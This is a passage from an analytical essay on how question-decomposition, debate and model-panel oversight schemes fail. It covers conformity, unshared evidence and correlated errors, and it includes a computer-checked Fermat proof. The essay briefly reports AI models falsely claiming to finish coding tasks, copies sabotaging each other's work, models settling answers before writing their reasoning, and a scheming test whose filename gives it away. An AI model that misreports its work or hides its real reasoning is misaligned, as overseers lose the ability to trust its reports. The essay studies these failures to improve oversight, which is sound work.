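One ally made no useful difference to the small and medium models, which mostly gave up the wrong answer only as it lost its majority. They behaved roughly as if each peer were a separate piece of evidence. That would be sensible if the peers were independent, but seven copies of one model may provide little more evidence than one. The large models conformed much less and responded to the first ally. However, there were only four of them, and "large" here starts at 27 billion parameters, so the leading companies' models may behave differently.

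A model's written reasoning may not show that it conformed. Batra and colleagues interrupted models that were about to change their answer, after they had read their peers' messages but before they had written any reasoning. In Qwen3.5-9B, 65.4% of the changes were already settled at that point, compared with 22.3% of the changes the model made when reconsidering alone. The gap was smaller in the other two models, and smallest in Llama. A supervisor reading the transcript would see an argument for the new answer, but the model had often chosen that answer before writing the argument.

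*Conformity Mitigations* reports that instructions that make a model resist wrong peers, such as telling it to trust itself, also make it ignore right ones, because they don't include any information about which peers are right. Information about reliability might work better. In Batra and colleagues' tests, a peer's stated track record swayed all three models more than its professional status did. An organiser could supply measured track records, at least on subjects where someone can check the answers.

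### Hidden profiles for models

Stasser and Titus's students failed to pool facts that only one of them knew. Li, Naito and Shirado built 65 tasks of the same kind for groups of models in *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025). In one, four agents choose where to evacuate. One agent is told that the water in the river is just below the bridge to West City, and another that a dam upstream is about to release water. Neither fact alone rules out West City, but together they do. The other two agents are given the facts that rule out the second town, which leaves North Hill.

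Averaged over 15 models, groups chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, while a single model with all the facts chose correctly 80.7% of the time. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, reached 67.1% in groups and 98.1% with all the facts. GPT-4.1 had generated most of the tasks, and Li and colleagues kept only those it could solve with all the facts but not with only some of them. This selection guarantees a gap before discussion, but discussion could still have closed it.

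People did somewhat better than GPT-4.1 on the three tasks that both tried. Discussion raised human groups from 12.5% to 38.5%, just over half the way to the 60.4% that people reached with all the facts. It raised GPT-4.1 from 0.8% to 23.3%, less than a third of the way to the 73.3% it reached with all the facts.

Li and colleagues then looked for the cause, using 18 of the tasks:

| Procedure | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
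|---|---|---|
| Ordinary discussion | 3.7% | 17.3% |
| An extra agent summarises each round | 24.1% | 71.3% |
| Structured exchange, then a vote | 80.0% | 72.7% |
| Every agent must state all its facts first | 92.6% | 98.2% |

In the structured exchange, each agent gives one or two relevant facts and a reason why the currently favoured option might be wrong. After two rounds, each agent sums up the evidence and votes. The models could evidently use the facts once they had them, and ordinary discussion failed because the facts never came up. Asking GPT-4.1 agents to share everything raised their accuracy to only 46.7% on the three original tasks. Requiring agents to disclose facts is easy when each has only a handful, but an agent that has read a thousand pages has to choose what to mention.

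Later work suggests that using the facts can be a separate difficulty from sharing them. *Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (2026) finds this in groups of models and cites a similar finding about people, who shared more information when an AI facilitated but decided no better. *Consilience* (2026) describes a controller that decides what agents exchange and when. For 11 of 12 models, groups using the best settings matched or beat a single model that had all the facts, by 13 percentage points on average. A model that gets every fact at once can still overlook some, so releasing them in stages may help it weigh each one.

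### Ten papers with one hidden assumption

Bowkis and colleagues consider a harder kind of combination, in which the answer to each part of the problem is a probability. They imagine AI agents doing safety research on their own successor. The results feed into an overall estimate of the chance that the successor is scheming, meaning that it pursues a hidden goal. The agents produce ten papers, each giving some evidence that the successor is not scheming. If all ten rely on the same unproven theory of how AI systems behave, the evidence is much weaker than it looks, even if every paper is right about its own results.

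If the odds of safety start out even, ten independent findings that each triple them raise them to 3¹⁰, or about 59,000, to 1, while ten restatements of one such finding raise them only to 3 to 1.

A shared assumption falls somewhere in between. Suppose that, if the assumption is true, each paper would come out favourable 90% of the time for a safe system and 30% for an unsafe one. If it is false, each comes out favourable 90% of the time either way. With a 10% chance that it is false, the odds after ten favourable papers are

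**0.9¹⁰ / (0.9 × 0.3¹⁰ + 0.1 × 0.9¹⁰) ≈ 10 to 1**

Three papers would already give 7.5 to 1, and no number of papers could give more than 10 to 1. But if a test cut the chance that the assumption is false to 1%, the same ten papers would give about 100 to 1.

Debate and amplification have no satisfactory way to combine several probability estimates into one, according to Bowkis and colleagues. When debaters split a claim into the steps of a deductive argument, recombining them is simple, because the claim holds if every step does. Probability estimates alone do not determine the combined probability. Whoever combines them also has to know how their errors depend on each other, and the same missing knowledge makes extremizing a forecast risky.

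The dependence can come from the agents' common training, from biases that human reviewers share, or from common methods and concepts. It can also change suddenly. If the successor learned to interfere with its own training, every paper that had assumed this was impossible would fail at once. Checking the papers in pairs can miss dependence among three or more. For example, three findings could each be wrong half the time, with the third wrong exactly when the first two are both right or both wrong. The errors of any two would be independent, but all three would be wrong together a quarter of the time, rather than the eighth expected if all three errors were independent.

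Human research has the same weakness, as Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge, but they expect it to be worse with AI agents, which have more in common with one another and can produce far more papers than anyone can compare. Measurements of shared error support the claim that the agents have more in common, though they come from short questions with known answers, not from research. A person at the top of a question tree can also ask what the ten papers all assume, but copies of the model that wrote the papers may answer, and they may overlook the same assumption again.

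### Remedies and how they have fared

One remedy is to model the dependence. Bowkis and colleagues point to Bayesian belief networks, diagrams used in engineering safety cases to record which uncertainties depend on which. In the illustration above, the shared assumption would be a single node with ten papers depending on it. This works only for assumptions that somebody has noticed. Bowkis and colleagues also propose testing whether AI agents can predict sets of related events well, to see whether the agents handle such dependence correctly.

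Statistical corrections for panels of judges have done little so far. Kohli tried weighting judges by accuracy and estimating their error patterns from the votes. These methods closed at most 11% of the gap between the panel and independent judges. Weights based on the correlations closed 21% on one dataset but did worse than a plain vote on another. Hossain and colleagues found that the best rule for combining votes depended on whether most judges or only a few shared the errors. They trained a program to choose the rule using a small set of trusted examples, and it chose a plain majority vote on all eight new datasets.

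A simpler correction does work for comparisons between two AI systems. When ten judges each assess 100 pairs of answers, they cast 1,000 votes, but Hossain and colleagues count each pair as one observation, which gives 100. In up to 28% of their comparisons, one system looked significantly better only when they treated the votes as independent. The correction makes the stated uncertainty more accurate but doesn't improve the judges.

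Another idea is to use fewer, more informative pieces of evidence. Bowkis and colleagues suggest that an agent could condense a body of research into a few new studies, scored by how well a second agent can predict the original conclusions from them. People could then check those studies properly. This remains a proposal, and if the whole body of research rests on a false assumption, new studies that rest on it too would score very well because they would predict the original conclusions. If an agent picked out a few key papers instead, people would have to trust that agent's selection.

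Using diverse judges is the most tested remedy, but choosing them from several companies is not enough. When Kohli kept only the best judge from each of the seven families, the panel went from being equivalent to 2.2 independent judges to 1.9. Hossain and colleagues found that frontier models from different companies were about as correlated as three Gemini models. Mixing strong and weak models helped more. Adding five small open models to six frontier ones raised the equivalent number of independent judges from 1.9 to 3.8. It also raised the majority's accuracy on the same test from 90.0% to 91.5%, but the three models from OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI scored 93.3% on their own. On a test of safety judgments, the mixed panel scored 71.3% and those three scored 68.0%.

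Even mixing different models from one company can reduce shared errors a little. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026) reports that three copies of a Claude model, asked to interpret a teammate's behaviour, were all wrong 4.7 to 18.6 times as often as they would be if their errors were independent. A team of different Claude models jointly misread a teammate in 7.5% of cases, compared with 9.0% for copies of Opus, although the mixed team's members were less accurate individually.

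Tieman and Markou propose a way to choose judges before anyone has measured their errors. They compressed pairs of models' ordinary written answers with a standard program, which saves more space when two texts share patterns, and corrected for how often each character appears. The least similar fifth of pairs had about half as much excess shared error as the most similar. Similarity of meaning did not predict excess shared error. They have not yet tested whether panels chosen this way are more accurate.

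Organisers could also give each model different evidence, as *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) proposes. Models that read different documents are less likely to make the same mistake. But each model would then hold facts the others lack, and Li and colleagues' groups failed under that arrangement, so organisers would also have to make the models disclose what they found.

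## Which failures carry over to amplification schemes

Nobody has run a large amplification scheme on the kind of question that calls for one, so predictions about how it would fail rely heavily on evidence from human groups. In 2022, AI alignment researchers John Wentworth, Wei Dai and Rohin Shah argued online about how far that evidence applies.

### Bureaucracies and very long jury trials

Wentworth called HCH an infinite bureaucracy and debate an extremely long jury trial, and thought those descriptions were almost enough reason to reject them. He admitted that the piece was a one-sided rant and that his considered views were kinder, but it makes a serious argument. Companies have a strong financial incentive to divide mental work well, yet they still do it badly. A business owner and a lawyer who draw up a contract together usually produce a worse one than an owner who knows contract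 law, presumably because each knows things that the other needs but wouldn't think to ask about. Wentworth had seen the same problem between product designers and engineers, and pointed out that nobody has found a good general fix despite the money to be made from one.

A commenter who had designed hardware explained why this might happen even in a good team. The ten people on such a team constantly had to explain things to each other, because the best solution to a laser problem might be a different algorithm or a second look at what users really needed. If a hundred people each had a tenth of the time, nobody would understand enough of the project to spot such solutions.

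Wentworth also cited Ought's programming relays. A participant told him that the shared notes were mostly useless and that eventually one person would ignore them and solve the puzzle alone. The relays had no control group, so they are weaker evidence than he suggested. They also fit Shah's view. Before anyone had played, Shah predicted that ten-minute turns would slow work on one hard puzzle more than fiftyfold, though he would have been more hopeful about thirty-minute turns.

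### Persuasive answers on the way up

Wentworth also argues that HCH could fail without anyone having bad intentions. Suppose someone deep in the tree ignores their question and replies with an argument that the person at the top urgently needs to know something else. If the argument is gripping enough, the next person up passes it on, and so does the one after. A huge tree would produce many such messages, and those that reached the top would be the ones people found hardest not to pass on, whether or not they were true.

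A small model shows when this matters. Let k be the number of replies each person reads, and t the chance that a reader lets a gripping falsehood into their own answer. While such falsehoods are rare, each level of the tree multiplies the share of tainted answers by about

**k × t**

Falsehoods spread if the number of replies each person reads, multiplied by the share of falsehoods they fail to stop, is above 1, and die out if it is below 1. Someone who reads three replies therefore has to stop more than two-thirds of the falsehoods in them. If readers stop none, and one bottom-level answer in a thousand contains a falsehood, the share of tainted answers grows to 2.7% after three levels, 52% after six and 89% after seven.

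Careful readers would stop most gripping falsehoods, but copies of one person all fall for the same ones. Suppose only one gripping falsehood in a hundred fools this person, but it does so every time. The starting share is then one in 100,000, and it still reaches 45% after ten levels. Cutting the starting share a hundredfold delays the spread by about four levels.

This is close to a worst case, because a person who asked what a tunnel costs has little use for an urgent warning about something else and would often not pass it on. Shah agreed that this kind of selection could become a major problem, but did not think evidence from real organisations showed it was enough to make teams useless. Wentworth said he would be much more optimistic if the people in the tree could run experiments.

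### What changes when the workers are copies

Dai replied that Wentworth had applied intuitions about real institutions to a setting that differs in two ways. First, copies of one person have the same interests, unlike the people in an institution. Economic theories about why firms exist and why markets waste resources depend on people having different interests, and without that assumption most of the waste would disappear from the theories. Second, institutions limit the number of coordinators because people are expensive, while a tree can include any number of them. Dai also doubted HCH, but he thought Wentworth was too confident.

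Wentworth answered that he had worked at start-ups of about twenty people who broadly shared a goal and still had plenty of coordination problems. Another commenter described a shared house during the pandemic where everyone trusted each other to be honest. The housemates had spent hours every week negotiating rules about infection risk, until they replaced most of the rules with a charge for each unit of risk a person took. The price helped because nobody knew how much an outing was worth to the others. Dai accepted the example, but thought that unlimited free labour could do this sort of detailed work, and that distortions from conflicting interests might be a different kind of problem.

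Shah's list of differences overlapped with Dai's:

| Difference from a human organisation | Answer |
|---|---|
| Staff often don't share the organisation's goals | Wentworth: imitations of people would keep human habits, such as hiding evidence against their own answers |
| One model fills every post, so a sophisticated way of working costs no more to set up for a million copies than for ten | Wentworth accepted this, but said that proposals should then give it a central place and that people should test it on humans now |
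| A hundred rounds of training with two subquestions each approximate a team of 2¹⁰⁰ | Wentworth: bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow |
| Outsiders force rules on large organisations | Another commenter: safety rules for AI systems could have the same effect |

On the first point, Shah was thinking of an AI system trained to do a task at roughly human level, but without a person's other desires. On the third, he agreed that larger teams are a reason for hope only if each one does at least slightly better than the next smaller one.

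Tests on AI agents have since given both sides some support. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes teams of copies that spent 12 hours building a computer game. In teams of 80, copies of Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 proposed 876 and 980 changes to the shared code but merged few of them, and the share merged fell as teams grew. Copies of Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview avoided conflicting changes mainly by each keeping to its own files. Only copies of Sonnet 5 both shared files and merged most of their work. Assigning roles or appointing a chief executive made little difference.

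These agents had coordination problems even though they had no careers or departments to protect, so Wentworth was right that a shared goal does not remove such problems. But unlike the head of a civil service, a developer can improve every worker at once by training a better model.

Copies can also acquire conflicting interests if people give them conflicting instructions. When Anthropic told three copies of a model to rewrite the same program in three different languages, the copies sabotaged each other's work, although 98% of the runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce. Subquestions of a single question should rarely conflict so directly.

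Whether splitting a task helps depends heavily on the task. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with small teams on six kinds of work. On financial analysis, where agents could study news, filings and operations separately, teams with a coordinator did 81% better than a single agent. In a crafting game where each step depends on the one before, every kind of team did worse, by 39% to 70%. The average difference over all six was close to zero. Coordination left the teams less computation for the work itself, because they had the same total computing budget as the single agent. HCH assumes unlimited labour, so these losses count more against a tree with a realistic budget than against the idealized version.

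### Failure by failure

The human record therefore seems a good guide where a failure came from missing information or awkward handovers, and a poor one where it came from people's motives. The table applies that test to each failure:

| Failure | Cause in people | HCH-style trees | Debate | Model panels | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status pressure | Reluctance to contradict important colleagues | Absent if replies carry no names | Judges may defer to the AI | Weak | Weakens |
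| Fatigue | Long sessions | Absent | Present in human judges | Absent | Disappears for models |
| Recombination paradoxes | Majority votes on linked questions | Absent with one judge per question | Mostly absent | Present if members differ | Weakens for yes-or-no answers, stays for probabilities |
| Cascades | People see answers but not the evidence behind them | Present at every level | Weaker, because an opponent can object | Present in discussion, absent in a secret vote | Stays |
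| Anchoring by question wording | No scale of one's own | Present, as the asker picks the words | Present, as debaters pick the numbers | Present, as all members read one prompt | Stays |
| Unshared evidence | People repeat what others already know | Present, as replies cover only what was asked | Weaker if a debater gains by revealing it | Present | Stays |
| Omitted branches | People don't notice what a list lacks | Present, as copies write every list | Weaker if the opponent may point out gaps | Present | Worsens in trees, weakens in debate |
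| Overconfidence | Ranges too narrow, agreement taken for accuracy | Present, as doubts drop out of short replies | Present in judges | Present, as copies agree easily | Worsens |
| Shared error | Common training and sources | Present, as every node is a copy | Present if debaters share a blind spot | Present | Worsens |

### Failures that fade

A person in a question tree does not need to know who wrote a reply, which removes the kind of pressure that RAND's researchers wanted anonymity to prevent. But people can still conform to an anonymous group. Tolon's panellists saw only a group figure, and most moved toward it even though it was false. In a debate, human judges may also defer to the AI itself. The freelancers Recchia and colleagues tested ended up no more accurate than if they had accepted every answer without reading it.

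A model that starts each question afresh does not tire as it works through them, and copies of a model do not leave a panel because they are busy or expect to lose. The evidence from Swedish nurses suggests that even people change little over a working day. But models take shortcuts for reasons other than tiredness. Bowkis and colleagues cite a test with impossible coding tasks in which GPT-5.5 falsely reported finishing the task in 29% of samples.

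The doctrinal paradox, in which majority votes on related questions contradict each other, needs several judges who disagree in a particular pattern. It can't arise in a tree with one person at each question, or among copies that all judge alike. It can reappear if an organiser puts three different judges on each question as a precaution. Combining probabilities is a harder problem, because a single judge would still have to work out how the errors in ten papers depend on each other.

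### Failures that stay

In the urn example, people went against their own evidence because of what others had announced. The person who combines answers in a question tree usually has no evidence of their own on the subquestions, so they are even less likely to reject a false answer. This closely resembles what happened to McGregor's subjects, who based their predictions on membership figures five times too large.

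Anthropic tested how well models notice an unreliable source. An agent chose between options, such as two routes, using reports from four scouts, without being warned that one of them sometimes lied. As the lies became more frequent, the accuracy of route choices stayed near 85% with Mythos 5 but fell to 62% with the Sonnet models. The agent could detect the lies because the scouts' reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report. A neatly divided tree of subquestions has little overlap, since a good split avoids asking for the same thing twice.

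Whoever writes a subquestion chooses its unit, its wording and any number in it, and the person who answers may see nothing else. These choices can sway the answer as a plaintiff's demand can sway a jury, but there is no opposing lawyer to challenge them. HCH imitates a person's answers, so it would also imitate the effect of the wording, and every copy would be swayed in the same way. But an organiser can put the question to a fresh copy in different words, while a court can't do that with jurors who have already heard a demand for $10 million.

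Groups of models still fail to share evidence in the newest tests, though the strongest model does better. Anthropic had groups of four copies of the same model choose between two options, with the decisive facts split among the copies, and ran the test 400 times for each model. Groups of Mythos 5 chose correctly about 85% of the time. Groups of the other models were right only 17% to 36% of the time, below the 50% expected from guessing, although a single copy with all the facts was nearly always right.

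More discussion does not reliably help. When Li and colleagues varied discussion length on three tasks, GPT-4.1 groups were right 23% of the time after fifteen rounds and 13% after twenty. Discussion raised accuracy by 35 percentage points in groups of three and by less than one point in groups of seven. The trend between those sizes was uneven, and each group size above four had only five tasks, so the effect of size is less certain than the failure itself.

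A question tree has a related weakness even though nobody in it is defending a preference. A reply covers what the asker asked, and people can't ask for a fact they don't know exists. Wentworth's business owner and lawyer are in this position. Debate does better if revealing the fact would help one side win, which may be why it worked best when debaters could read a text the judge couldn't see.

### Failures that get worse

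The mechanics who judged a shortened fault tree did not notice how much was missing, but a workshop could have asked several mechanics to draw their own trees. If ten people draw trees independently, and each has a 30% chance of forgetting a particular cause, all ten forget it about six times in a million. But if ten copies always forget the same things, all ten forget it 30% of the time. Debate offers more protection, because an opponent with different knowledge can name the missing cause. The rules have to allow this, though, and in Ought's film-review study the rebutters could only quote from the review.

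Overconfidence grows when short replies leave out doubts. Suppose every answer depends on four others being right, and the sixteen answers two levels down are each 90% likely to be right. If their errors are independent, the answer at the top is only 19% likely to be right, but a person who reads four confident statements can't see that. A panel of copies also adds false confidence, because members who share an error agree about it. Even Kohli's nine different models sometimes agreed on the same error.

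Copies also make the same choices even when nothing forces them to. In one of Anthropic's tests, 18 of 30 agents that started work at the same time chose the same name for their branch of the code. In another, agents sharing a job queue all flooded it, and in one run the system accepted 117 of the 2.4 million requests it received. The Gradient Institute, an Australian research organisation, calls it "monoculture collapse" when agents built on similar models are vulnerable to the same inputs.

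Human groups share errors too, but Bowkis and colleagues give two reasons why reviewers would find an AI system's errors harder to catch. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Some of the remaining mistakes will be ones that no person would make and no reviewer looks for. Their example is an agent that writes a test for hidden goals and saves it as "scheming_test.py", so the model being tested can tell its purpose from the filename.

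### A proof with 29,500 intermediate theorems

Splitting and recombining work has nevertheless succeeded on one very large task. In September 2026 Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. Dozens of Claude agents wrote it in 11 days, proving 29,500 intermediate theorems. One researcher gave occasional broad instructions, such as which part to finish soon.

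The first attempts failed because the agents lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after moving to Prove2Me, a platform built partly by researchers at Columbia University's DAPLab. DAPLab (2026) describes the platform's central idea as a single tree of mathematical statements linked by proofs. Any agent could split a statement into smaller ones, and the others could look up which pieces were ready to work on. The early failures fit Wentworth's claim that coordination is hard even without politics, and the agents' success after the move fits Shah's claim that identical workers can all adopt a better way of working with little effort.

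*Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a second run in which 1,000 agents reproduced the proof in 28.7 hours, using general-purpose tools and without steering from a researcher. The agents started with a list of 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence sketch of the route and 47 lemmas from the first proof. The first team had also followed a plan, a published, simplified version of Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof. Both runs therefore show that agents can fill in and extend a good plan, but provide less evidence about whether they could have found one.

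Their steps were in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. If people had checked the 29,500 theorems instead, and each theorem had an independent 0.1% chance of being flawed and accepted anyway, the chance that the whole proof was sound would have been less than one in a trillion. When Lean rejects a step, the agent tries again, so a mistake takes time to fix but does not enter the proof.

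Trying again is much more dangerous with a fallible judge. Suppose a share s of an agent's attempts are right, and the judge passes every right attempt and a share f of the wrong ones. If the agent keeps trying until something passes, the chance that the accepted attempt is wrong is

**f(1 − s) / (s + f(1 − s))**

If 10% of the agents' attempts are correct (s = 10%), and the judge accepts all of those and 5% of the wrong ones (f = 5%), then 31% of the accepted attempts are wrong. With a proof checker, f is practically zero, so almost no accepted attempts are wrong, even if the agents fail often.

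Machine checking also removes several other failures in the table. The formal statement of a lemma contains everything another agent needs to use it, so no context is lost. The checker rejects a proof that omits a case. It also rejects a false step, no matter how many copies agree on it or how persuasive the argument for it is. The steps combine by deduction, so nobody has to estimate how their errors depend on each other.

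People still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means. This was easy for Fermat's Last Theorem, because the statement could be compared automatically with the one in Mathlib, the main community library of such proofs. Nobody has an agreed formal statement of "this AI system is safe". Bowkis and colleagues call judging whether an experiment is relevant to that claim a fuzzy task, meaning that it has no clear criteria and reasonable experts may disagree. They think splitting such a task is still worthwhile if each part is easier to judge than the whole, but nobody knows how often this is true in safety research.

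Kevin Buzzard, a mathematician with a five-year grant to produce the same proof, also drew a narrow lesson. According to The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*, he thinks the result shows a great deal about what formalisation can now do but nothing about mathematics.

Wentworth said in 2022 that he was much more optimistic about factoring problems in mathematics than in anything that touches the real world. He also granted that production lines and competitive markets split problems well. He objected that a plan to align AI by splitting questions has to split all of them, and that a single part people can't split may ruin the whole plan. The Fermat proof rules out the broader view that large teams of copies are bound to fail at long, interdependent work, but it does not refute his objection.

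### Safeguards

The Fermat result suggests giving machines every check they can do reliably. A program can test code, an experiment can test a prediction, and a proof checker can test a deduction, which leaves people more time to examine the definitions and the claim itself. Where the judge has to be a person or a model, organisers should limit an agent's retries and leave the final decision to a judge whose verdicts were not used to train the agent.

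Organisers can guard against cascades by having each reply include the evidence behind it and by making some subquestions overlap so that a false answer contradicts a true one. They can also recheck a random sample of answers. If 1% of the answers in a tree are wrong, thoroughly checking 299 of them at random gives a 95% chance of finding at least one error. Sampling measures how reliable the tree is overall, but would probably miss a single fatal flaw.

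A coordinator who checks work before combining it may help too. Kim, Gu and colleagues estimated that errors multiplied 17-fold in teams whose members worked in isolation and about 4-fold in teams with a coordinator. The amount of error multiplication did not predict performance once they accounted for other coordination overhead, so the benefit is less certain than those estimates suggest.

Unshared evidence is the failure with the best-tested remedy, which is to have everyone state their facts before anyone states a preference. Appointing a dissenter is less dependable. In Li and colleagues' tests, one dissenter in a group of four raised GPT-4.1's accuracy from 23% to 49% but cut Gemini 2.5 Flash's from 89% to 31%. General instructions to be sceptical can also backfire, because an agent that distrusts liars more may also ignore the one colleague who knows something new. Giving the agent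 each source's track record would let it distrust the right ones.

Organisers can detect anchoring by putting important questions to fresh copies in several wordings, with different units and different branches, and checking how much the answers change. Asking for a comparison with known cases also gives the answerer a scale. To catch omitted branches, organisers should have people and models with different backgrounds draw the tree separately before anyone merges the results, and should let a debater win by naming something the other side left out. A direct estimate from someone who has never seen the tree is another check.

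To correct for overconfidence, organisers should mix seed questions like Cooke's, whose answers they already know, with the real questions at every level. They can then measure how often "90% sure" is right and include the corrected probabilities in replies. To reduce shared error, they should choose judges that have rarely made the same mistakes, since the company that made a judge is a poor guide to which errors it shares with others. A person or a model from another family should also look for assumptions that all the answers share.

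People who judge many debates or samples need protection from easy answers more than from tiredness. Each judge should get the cases in a separate random order, including some with known flaws, and should have to say what is wrong with any answer they reject.
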